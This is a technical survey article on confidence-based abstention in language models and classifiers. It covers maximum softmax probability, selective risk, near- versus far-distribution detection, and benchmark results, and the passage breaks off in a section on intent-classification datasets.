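# Confidence-based abstention in language models on questions close to their training distribution

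## What is abstention by confidence, and which questions are near-distribution?

A language model abstains when it withholds a direct answer and instead says "I don't know", asks for a missing detail, or points out that the question rests on a mistake. The simplest method is confidence-based abstention, in which software computes a confidence score from the model's output probabilities and releases the answer only if the score reaches a fixed threshold. This works fairly well when the model spreads its probability over several candidate answers. It works badly on questions that look ordinary but have no correct answer, or none that the system can give.

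The idea is older than deep learning. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a neural network with a built-in option to decline, traces this "reject option" to Chow's work in 1957. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory of its central trade-off in 2010, describing how many inputs a system must decline to reach a target accuracy.

With language models, declining came to cover more kinds of reply. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, survey the field and treat abstention as a spectrum, with partial cases such as a reply that declines and then guesses anyway. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, count a reply as abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, adds caveats, or picks out the part of the prompt that nobody could answer. A threshold is blunter than either definition. It yields "answer" or "don't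 answer", with no hint as to whether a clarifying question or a correction would have been the right reply. (Wen and colleagues also include refusals of harmful requests, which are a separate matter.)

### From scores to a decision

The method began with classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Take a bank's assistant that sorts customers' messages into "pay a bill", "report fraud" and "change PIN". For each class the network computes a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

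p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 3 increases its probability to 0.84, because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, even when a message belongs to none of them.

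The largest of these probabilities, 0.67 in the first case, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made it the standard baseline for detecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs from outside its training distribution. They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0 (some papers write these as 50 and 100). AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores before anyone has decided how cautious a system should be.

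Their results explain why MSP became so popular despite being rather crude. It was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top-class probability of 91%, and a classifier of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. But correct answers to real inputs tended to score even higher, so MSP still ranked answers well. AUROC was 90 for telling digits from noise, and 93 for telling the photograph classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

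The same paper also reports a contrary result. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label words by part of speech, then gave it tweets and weblogs. MSP scored 80 at separating newspaper text from tweets but only 61 at separating it from weblogs, which their rough scale (they call it debatable) rates as poor. Average confidence was 93% on the weblogs and 81% on the tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to weblogs being closer in style to newswire.

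Turning a ranking into a decision takes a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use MSP under the name "softmax response", and remark that it had been part of neural-network folklore for years. They pair a classifier f with a selection function g. If the confidence score of an input x is at least θ, then g(x) = 1 and the system outputs f(x); otherwise g(x) = 0 and the output is "don't know". Two quantities describe how such a system performs:

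- Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers.

Raising θ lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, lowers the error rate too. To pick θ, Geifman and El-Yaniv sort a labelled sample by confidence and run a binary search over candidate thresholds. At each step they compute an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of mistakes above the candidate. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was right on about 93.5% of images. With a target of at most 1% error, it answered 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96%.

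The bound holds with 99.9% probability in those experiments, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. If the sample contains no false-premise questions, the guarantee does not cover them.

At each step, a language model applies a softmax, as the classifier does, over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the sequence likelihood, the language model's counterpart of MSP. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) draws the same analogy and calls this quantity "maximum sequence probability", which is also abbreviated MSP. Here MSP always means the classifier's score.

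The analogy has some theoretical support. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) derive the likelihood of a model's most likely answer as a principled measure of its uncertainty. They warn that low uncertainty does not guarantee a true answer, particularly where the training data are consistent but wrong.

### Near and far, semantic and background

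An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. They call a distribution out-of-distribution relative to a reference if practically all of its probability falls in regions where the reference has practically none. Both distributions are over pairs of an input and its label. A photograph of a car is therefore out-of-distribution for a classifier of animals, but a blurry photograph of a dog is not, because its correct label, "dog", is still one of the classifier's labels.

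*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text input into two kinds. Semantic features vary with the label. In a film review, for example, words such as "best" or "beautifully" indicate positive sentiment. Background features, such as the word "movie", have the same distribution whatever the label. Background shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in the background features, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, which use much the same words of praise. Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label, typically because the input belongs to a class the classifier never saw, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. The paper also counts unanswerable questions put to a question-answering system as semantic shift. Real inputs often shift in both ways, and the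 paper classifies them by the more prominent change.

Near and far describe how much an outside input resembles the inside ones. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a banking assistant, for which a request for a television programme is far from anything it handles and a request for a banking service it does not support is near. In an earlier version of the image benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), the near sets differ from the training data by semantic shift alone, while the far sets also have an obvious background shift. A near input therefore lacks the unfamiliar topic or style that would reveal a far one as an outside input.

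Inputs that resemble the training data in content tend to be harder to detect than less similar ones, but not always. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an AUROC for MSP of 76.0 on near sets and 85.2 on far ones. But it sorted the ImageNet sets into near and far partly by how well detectors performed on them, so some of that gap comes from the sorting itself. On CIFAR-10, where it sorted by image content, the gap is smaller, with 88.0 for near and 90.7 for far. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the gap reverses, with 80.3 for near and 77.8 for far.

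All this assumes that the training distribution can be identified. This is straightforward for a classifier with a fixed dataset, whose examples and classes can be listed, but harder for a language model trained on much of the web, because hardly any topic or phrasing is certain to be missing. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, and then adding typing errors to the test stories. The researchers could therefore be nearly certain what the model had never seen, which isn't possible with a commercial chatbot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the distribution a language model faces in use also includes people's goals, the style of the prompt and even the scoring rule. A model may look robust only because a benchmark resembles its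 pretraining data.

A question is near-distribution for a language model if it shares topic, form and vocabulary with questions the model answers well, yet falls outside what the model can answer correctly. This is a matter of degree, which can be roughly measured by how well a simple classifier separates answerable questions from the rest using only their words. Wagner (2026) trained such a classifier in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. Its AUROC was 0.87 on SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions lean towards the philosophical, and 0.59 on CREPE, where every question comes from the same Reddit forum and about a quarter contain a false presupposition. By this rough measure, the answerable and unanswerable questions are much more alike in CREPE than in SelfAware, so a result on CREPE is better evidence about near-distribution questions than the same result on SelfAware.

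### Four kinds of question

Four kinds of question cause the problem. Each is easiest to understand next to a very similar question that has an answer.

| Kind | Question that calls for abstention | Answerable twin |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Who was the first person to bake bread? | Who was the first person to walk on the Moon? |
| False-premise | In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature? | In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
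| Underspecified | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much do I give my dog? | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much do I give my 10 kg dog? |
| Slightly out-of-scope | (To an assistant that can look up only the amounts of bills) When is my water bill due? | (To the same assistant) How much is my water bill? |

An unanswerable question, in the narrow sense of the first row, has no documented and commonly accepted answer, and more detail would not help. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, as the Curie example does, since her prizes were in physics and chemistry. An underspecified question lacks a detail that would settle it. The dog example comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who further distinguish missing background information from doubt about what the user wants. Some papers also use "unanswerable" more loosely, to cover the first three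 rows together.

Unlike the other kinds of question, out-of-scope questions have a good answer that the assistant has no means of giving, such as the due date of a water bill. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) provided a widely used collection of these requests, and every method tested on it struggled to identify them. Most of the requests were nevertheless far from those the assistant supports. When Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of them against two of the dataset's domains, they found four about banking and none about credit cards. To get nearer requests, they removed some intents from the assistant's list and kept closely related ones. For instance, they removed "bill due" and kept "bill balance". The last row of the table uses that pair.

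Twins are useful because they hold topic and difficulty roughly constant, so a difference in confidence has fewer possible causes. Kirichenko and colleagues made many of them from three benchmarks of math and science problems by pairing each original with a copy that had everything before the final question deleted. This method is quick and objective, but the copy is shorter than the original, so a detector could pick up on length instead of the missing information.

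With the first three kinds, the problem is in the question, before any answer is given. Answerability is whether a question, as asked, has a determinate correct answer. Correctness is whether the answer given to an answerable question is right. The survey by Wen and colleagues defines answerability as a function a(x) of the question alone, and confidence as a function c(x, y) of the question and the response. In their scheme, a system should abstain completely if either is zero. A rule that thresholds confidence uses only c, so it relies on c to identify unanswerable questions as well.

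Wagner turns the distinction into three states: correct answers to answerable questions, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions. A good policy releases answers in the first state and withholds them in the other two. Where out-of-scope questions fit depends on the model. For a classifier with a closed list of classes, they behave like unanswerable questions because no listed class is right, but for a general-purpose language model they look more like answerable questions that the model will probably get wrong. Wagner's labels on SelfAware record whether a determinate answer exists, not whether a given model can find it.

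### A worked example

Suppose a language model answers eight questions and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The invented scores and answers below separate the two kinds of failure more clearly than real ones would.

| Question | Model's answer | State | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Correct | 0.97 |
| When did Marie Curie win the chemistry Nobel? | 1911 | Correct | 0.91 |
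| When did Marie Curie win the literature Nobel? | 1911 | False premise | 0.88 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | Correct | 0.84 |
| How many moons does Mars have? | Two | Correct | 0.78 |
| At 5 mg per kg, how much do I give my dog? | 50 mg | Underspecified | 0.76 |
| Who was Finland's second president? | Svinhufvud | Wrong (Relander) | 0.55 |
| What is the atomic number of hafnium? | 74 | Wrong (72) | 0.40 |

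With no threshold, the system answers all eight questions, and four of those answers should have been withheld, an error rate of 50%. With a threshold of 0.70, it answers only the six questions on which it is most confident. Coverage falls to 6/8, or 75%, and the error rate among answered questions falls to 2/6, or 33%. This threshold removes both wrong answers to answerable questions, but the system still answers both defective questions. Excluding those too requires a threshold above 0.88. At 0.90, the system answers two questions, both correctly, and coverage falls to 25%.

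Coverage can also mean the share of correct answers that a policy still releases. Wagner uses this measure because counting refusals of defective questions as lost coverage seems unfair. A threshold of 0.70 releases all four correct answers. A threshold of 0.90 releases only two, because blocking the answers about the literature prize and the dog also means withholding the correct answers involving George Eliot and the moons of Mars.

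AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For correctness, the positives are the four correct answers and the negatives are the two wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in all eight, so the AUROC is 8/8 = 1.0.

For answerability, the positives are the six answerable questions and the negatives are the two defective ones, which score 0.88 and 0.76. The capital of Australia (0.97) and the chemistry prize (0.91) score higher than both negatives, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. *Middlemarch* (0.84) and Mars (0.78) score higher than only the dog question, which gives two more. Finland and hafnium score higher than neither. Six correctly ordered pairs out of twelve give an AUROC of 0.5, the level of chance, even though the same score separates right answers from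 wrong ones perfectly.

Pooling the two failures hides this. Comparing the four correct answers with all four cases that call for abstention gives 16 pairs and 14 wins, an AUROC of 0.875, which looks good. Leaving out the defective questions inflates the score even more, and published evaluations do leave them out. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, deliberately includes questions that its passages cannot answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues removed those questions to fit their prompts before testing sequence likelihood, and reported an AUROC of 0.836 on the remaining 310 answerable questions.

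## Why are classifiers confident about unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones?

A classifier's top probability measures how clearly one listed class stands out from the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. When a photograph from the training distribution gets a high top probability, it usually does belong to one of the classes, but a photograph of something the classifier never saw can also get a high probability while belonging to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole approach is flawed and that a better score won't fix it. Training only on familiar classes doesn't reward a classifier for learning the features that would distinguish unfamiliar ones.

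### From shared features to a confident label

An image classifier's early layers convert the image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts the features into one logit per class. Training adjusts all these layers so that the right class gets a high probability on the training images. This strengthens features that help tell the training classes apart, because they reduce the error. The network learns features that would distinguish those classes from everything else only by accident, since learning them doesn't reduce the error.

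Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (cats, trucks and airplanes), and it reached 95% accuracy. Only the cats were furry, so the network could succeed without learning how a cat differs from a dog. When the researchers gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. They then tried to pick out the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence cannot identify the dogs either, because the last layer computes the class probabilities from the features alone, so a dog with the same features as a cat gets the same probabilities.

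Another of their experiments measured confidence directly. A small network was trained on cars and trucks, then shown dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with nearly identical confidence to that on real trucks. Mislabelled data cannot explain this, because the pictures were clearly of dogs. The resemblance that matters is in the features that the network happens to use, since few people would say that a dog resembles a truck. The same input can therefore be near the training data for one network and far from it for another.

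The softmax adds a second cause. With two classes, the formula simplifies to:

p(truck) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_truck − z_car)))

The softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Suppose a real truck gets logits of 9 for "truck" and 5 for "car", while a dog gets −1 and −5. The difference is 4 both times, so the classifier gives both pictures a 0.98 probability of being a truck. The dog's low logits suggest that neither class fits, but the softmax discards this information. Because the probabilities for "car" and "truck" must sum to one, a picture with a few truck-like features and no car-like ones is classified as a truck with high confidence. A picture with equal amounts of both gets 0.5 for each class, which a threshold would catch. This is why MSP works as often as it does.

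Two other scores still reflect the overall size of the logits, which normalisation removes. The max-logit score is the largest logit, and the energy score uses log Σ exp(z). Both do better than MSP on some datasets. But normalisation is only part of the problem, because when Li and colleagues tested the two scores on ImageNet classifiers, each still accepted over 60% of outliers (inputs from outside the training distribution) on average at the usual threshold.

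### Ambiguous familiar images, unambiguous strange ones

Using maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect outliers assumes that uncertainty between labels is a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which listed class is right, from out-of-distribution uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Either can be high while the other is low.

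Many ImageNet photographs show several things, such as a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, so more than one of the 1,000 labels applies. Li and colleagues used existing human counts of the valid labels to select such photographs. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images, as they should be. Li and colleagues then compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection whose classes are not among the 1,000. Classifier confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of only around 0.6. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the outliers would also reject many ordinary photographs.

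Classifiers can also make the opposite error and be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, includes a class of striped images. Scores that Li and colleagues computed from the logits separated these images from ImageNet photographs about as well as chance.

To find out how common this is, they tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of outliers: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of species. For each classifier, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of outliers that also passed, known as the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95). With MSP, this share averaged 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, it ranged from 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large one pretrained on 142 million images.

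The threshold is lenient because it rejects only 5% of familiar inputs. A system that rejected more of them would also accept fewer unfamiliar ones. Resemblance to the training data makes the failure worse, but the failure is also common on inputs that are less similar. A standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD, which is close to its training data, and 70% of iNaturalist and 66% of Textures, which are further from it.

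Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on the Multi-NLI dataset to classify whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96% of familiar pairs correctly. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted about 95% of the pairs in SNLI, which come from image captions. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, they report 83% to 88% in their detailed results, depending on the score, but over 92% in their main text.

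The SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it looks. SNLI pairs have the same three labels as Multi-NLI pairs and differ mainly in background, so a classifier that accepts them may still label them correctly. QNLI is a better test because it changes the task itself.

### How much the features miss

A poor detection score might mean that the features contain nothing useful, or that the detector uses them badly. Li and colleagues separated these with an oracle, a simple linear classifier that they trained on the features of both familiar images and outliers, and tested on held-out examples of each. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. Whatever the oracle still gets wrong, they attribute to features that do not distinguish the two groups, and they call this error irreducible. (Strictly, a more flexible oracle might find something that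 a linear one misses, so the figure is an estimate.)

On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle made substantial errors with features from four common networks. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the irreducible error was over 5%. Practical detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, so they failed to use much of the useful information in the features.

Outliers can be hard to detect because most features are irrelevant to any particular set of them and obscure the few that matter. When Li and colleagues used the outliers themselves to find the most informative directions and computed Mahalanobis distance along those alone, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. A developer would therefore need to know the outliers beforehand to pick the right directions.

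### Would a model of the inputs do better?

An obvious alternative is to drop the classes and model the inputs. A generative model estimates a density p(x), which is high for inputs like the training data and low for inputs unlike them, so a threshold on p(x) looks like a principled way to detect outliers. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to a ratio:

p(x | outlier) / p(x | familiar)

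The best test for outliers divides an input's density among outliers by its density among familiar inputs, and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly gives −2 and +2 the same outlier score, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger numbers higher outlier scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions.

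The same thing happened with real features. When Li and colleagues fitted a density to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and then made the fit progressively worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step.

Density also depends on how finely a model divides its data into categories. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will rate any dog as far more unusual than any cat. This difference in ratings doesn't help detect airplanes as unfamiliar inputs. Even a diffusion model, a more powerful kind used in many image generators, failed badly on Textures, though it did reasonably well on iNaturalist. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy copies even though it had never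 trained on them.

### Repairs that help with some outliers

Ensembles are probably the most successful of the standard repairs. The developer trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities, in the hope that they will agree about familiar images and disagree about strange ones. The uncertainty of the average, measured as entropy, then has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

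Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of data about the familiar classes. With unlimited data, the ensemble members' disagreement would vanish, but outliers would still exist. They tested this on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate distribution over its last layer instead of separate networks. Outlier detection got worse as the training data grew.

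That argument concerns a limit, and real ensembles may be far from it. In *OpenOOD*, an ensemble had a higher near-distribution AUROC than plain MSP, 90.6 compared with 86.9 on CIFAR-10 and 82.7 compared with 80.1 on CIFAR-100, although each method was run only once. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, also found ensembles the most competitive method when a detector had to catch both misclassified images and outliers. No method did well on every type of input. Methods that caught misclassified images well did poorly on outliers, and some popular outlier methods made misclassified images harder to detect.

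Outlier exposure changes the training. The developer collects a set of outliers and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes whenever it sees one:

loss = (usual loss on familiar images) + α × (distance from even probabilities on outliers)

The weight α sets how much the second part counts. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α at 0.5 and photographs from ImageNet classes as the outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. However, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on images of familiar classes with a background shift, such as blurred or noisy copies. The network had learned to assign low confidence to unusual-looking pictures in general, including ones it could otherwise have classified.

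*OpenOOD* reports a worse near-distribution AUROC for the same method, 63.7 on CIFAR-100, which is well below plain MSP. Its outlier set included some images of familiar classes, and nobody had tuned the method for such a mixture, so the result reflects the method's sensitivity to the choice of outliers more than its best performance.

Adding an "unseen" class seems to attack the problem at its root, since the probability would then have somewhere else to go. Li and colleagues call it the most natural fix. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else", and tested it on the other 96 classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. Training on some outliers had taught the network about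 those outliers, and the ones closest to a familiar class were still the ones it missed. (Developers who train language models to abstain face the same question of how far their examples carry over.)

Li and colleagues found that combining confidence with feature distance helped on Textures with some networks, but had no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### How far large pretrained models closed the gap

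The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The two datasets contain photographs in a similar style but have different classes, so each can be used to test how a network trained on the other handles unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data.

At first the pair confirmed that near inputs are hard. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which modifies MSP in two ways. First, it divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 1,000, the score in effect ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the rest. Second, ODIN changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

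The improvement was much larger on images far from the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of cropped ImageNet pictures that passed the 95% threshold fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, but the share of CIFAR-100 pictures fell only from 57.1% to 47.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that passed barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%.

Liang and colleagues made the test harder by training on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and holding out the other 20. One network accepted 84.1% of the held-out images with plain MSP and 81.1% with ODIN. The best temperature for that network was 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. In one failure, the logits for a red pepper were much like those for an apple, one of the 80 training classes, across all 80 classes, so ODIN had no difference to amplify.

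Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that a better network could improve detection where a better score had not. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with thousands of classes. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96, against a previous best of about 85. Plain MSP reached 92. For comparison, one of the researchers sorted 3,780 images by hand, picking out those that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and also scored about 96.

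Some of the remaining errors were largely due to the datasets. The most familiar-looking "outliers" included a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat, and trucks that are hard to tell from CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

A detector with an AUROC of 92 can still misclassify many images. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, Fort and colleagues also had to flag 38% of the familiar images with MSP and 19% with Mahalanobis distance.

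Pretraining does not help every network equally. Two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored only 81 and 84 with MSP. A transformer pretrained on the same images without labels scored 81. Another transformer, pretrained with labels and stopped early to match the first one's accuracy, scored 89.

The last comparison may explain why Fort and colleagues' results are compatible with Li and colleagues' argument. ImageNet-21K includes everyday things such as cars and dogs, so pretraining on its labels probably taught the network to recognise many of the classes that later served as outliers. Li and colleagues saw something similar across 54 models. Detection of ImageNet-OOD generally improved along with ordinary accuracy, but pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, raised detection sharply while hardly changing accuracy. Li and colleagues accept that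 such pretraining reduces the problem. A network can separate unseen classes if its earlier training gave it the features to do so, but it is unclear whether it will have those features for a new outlier.

Two more of Fort and colleagues' experiments point the same way:

- They gave a pretrained network a single labelled image of each outlier class, and AUROC rose to 98.7.
- They used CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, as a classifier with only the CIFAR-100 class names on its list. AUROC was 69.5. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, with no new images, raised it to 94.7.

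Both improvements came from telling the system what the outliers would be. Progress was slower on a problem where this is impossible. Fort and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on DNA from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining raised the AUROC of MSP from 66 to 74, and Mahalanobis distance reached 77.

### Harder tests since then

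Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called the CIFAR tests saturated and built replacements with an image generator. They trained it to produce pictures that looked like the training images but made the members of an ensemble disagree, which they took as a sign that the content was unfamiliar. Both ensembles and the vision transformers of Fort and colleagues did worse on these pictures than on the standard tests. Since the researchers used a network rather than human judgment to determine what was unfamiliar, it's less certain that every picture fell outside the known classes.

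On ImageNet, a gap between near and far inputs is still visible in 2026. The usual near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes SSB-hard as 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories outside the 1,000 training classes, and NINCO as 5,879 images checked by hand to exclude familiar objects. iNaturalist serves as a far set. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) and *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) all report results for plain MSP as a baseline for newer methods.

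| AUROC of MSP, as reported in | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.5 |
| *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | 76.9 | 84.4 | 94.0 |
| *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | 71.8 | 81.7 | 89.9 |

Newer methods improve on these figures but do not close the gap between near and far sets. *Don't Replace, Complement* adds a second signal, computed from the network's features, to an existing score. This raised MSP's average on the two near sets from 78.3 to 82.6, but it raised the far average more, from 82.3 to 87.9. At the 95% threshold, the method in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* accepted 70% of SSB-hard images and 15% of iNaturalist images, compared with 81% and 37% for MSP. That 37% is far below the shares that Li and colleagues reported for iNaturalist with most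 of their networks, so their overall average of 66.5% may not hold for other networks and selections of images.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the failure. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which calls its findings complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, found a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on a different set of tests. But it also traced one very poor near-distribution result to a mistake in the benchmark, which had placed a class from the training data among the outliers and so penalised detectors for treating that class as familiar. Correcting the mistake raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

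## When does a text classifier's confidence miss near-distribution text?

A text classifier tends to be confident about an unfamiliar text when the words it uses to separate its classes still point to one of them. Such distinguishing features are hard to identify in photographs but often easy to identify in text, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses them to predict which outliers each kind of detector should miss.

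### What each score leaves out

The derivation splits a text x into its semantic features s and its background features b. It needs b to have the same distribution under every label, so that p(b | y) = p(b), and it needs s and b to be independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(s | y′) p(b) p(y′) = p(y | s)

The factor p(b) appears in every term and cancels. A classifier that had learned these probabilities exactly would therefore report the same confidence whatever the background, and its MSP would not register background shift at all. The probability of the text itself keeps both parts:

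log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b)

A language model can estimate p(x), usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity should detect background shift easily but semantic shift less well, because most words in a text are background and dominate the average. Suppose each word is one token, and a review has 18 background words with a negative log-probability of 3 each and two sentiment words with 5 each. The average is 3.2 and the perplexity is about 25. Perplexity rises only to 33 if the two sentiment words become much less expected, at 8 each, but to 60 if every background word becomes slightly less expected, at 4 each.

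So MSP depends on the part of the text that changes under semantic shift. It can still miss the shift, because the training data do not determine p(y | s) for an s that never occurred in them.

### News, reviews and trick sentences

The same paper tested both scores on 14 pairs of English datasets, and the results mostly match the derivation. On news items from topics the classifier had never seen (semantic shift), MSP had an AUROC of 78.9 and perplexity had 60.2. A second classifier had learned to label sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative. On Yelp reviews of businesses (background shift), MSP scored 57.5, not far above chance, and perplexity scored 98.7.

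The classifier was no less accurate on Yelp, so a system that declined those reviews because of their high perplexity would mostly withhold correct answers. For abstention, then, the Yelp result is not really a failure of confidence. The news result also shows that confidence can be useful on near-distribution text. Its score of 78.9 is far better than guessing, although it still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

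The pattern has exceptions. For example, MSP beat perplexity when a classifier trained on Multi-NLI received sentence pairs from RTE, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, even though the paper counts this as background shift.

Both scores generally failed on challenge sets, which researchers write or edit to mislead classifiers. These sets are the paper's closest match to false-premise questions, since many keep the topic and style of ordinary examples but change the detail that decides the answer. Perplexity scored 98.3 on one challenge set, HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words without meaning the same thing. HANS is generated from templates, so perplexity probably detected its unusual style rather than the misleading word overlap.

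### Requests that a bank's assistant does not support

Assistants that sort requests into intents provide the most direct test on near-distribution text. CLINC150, the dataset from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, and 1,200 requests that fit none of those intents. Some of these out-of-scope requests were crowd workers' failed attempts to write a supported request. The rest came from prompts on other topics, though only about 69% of the requests workers wrote for those prompts were out of scope.

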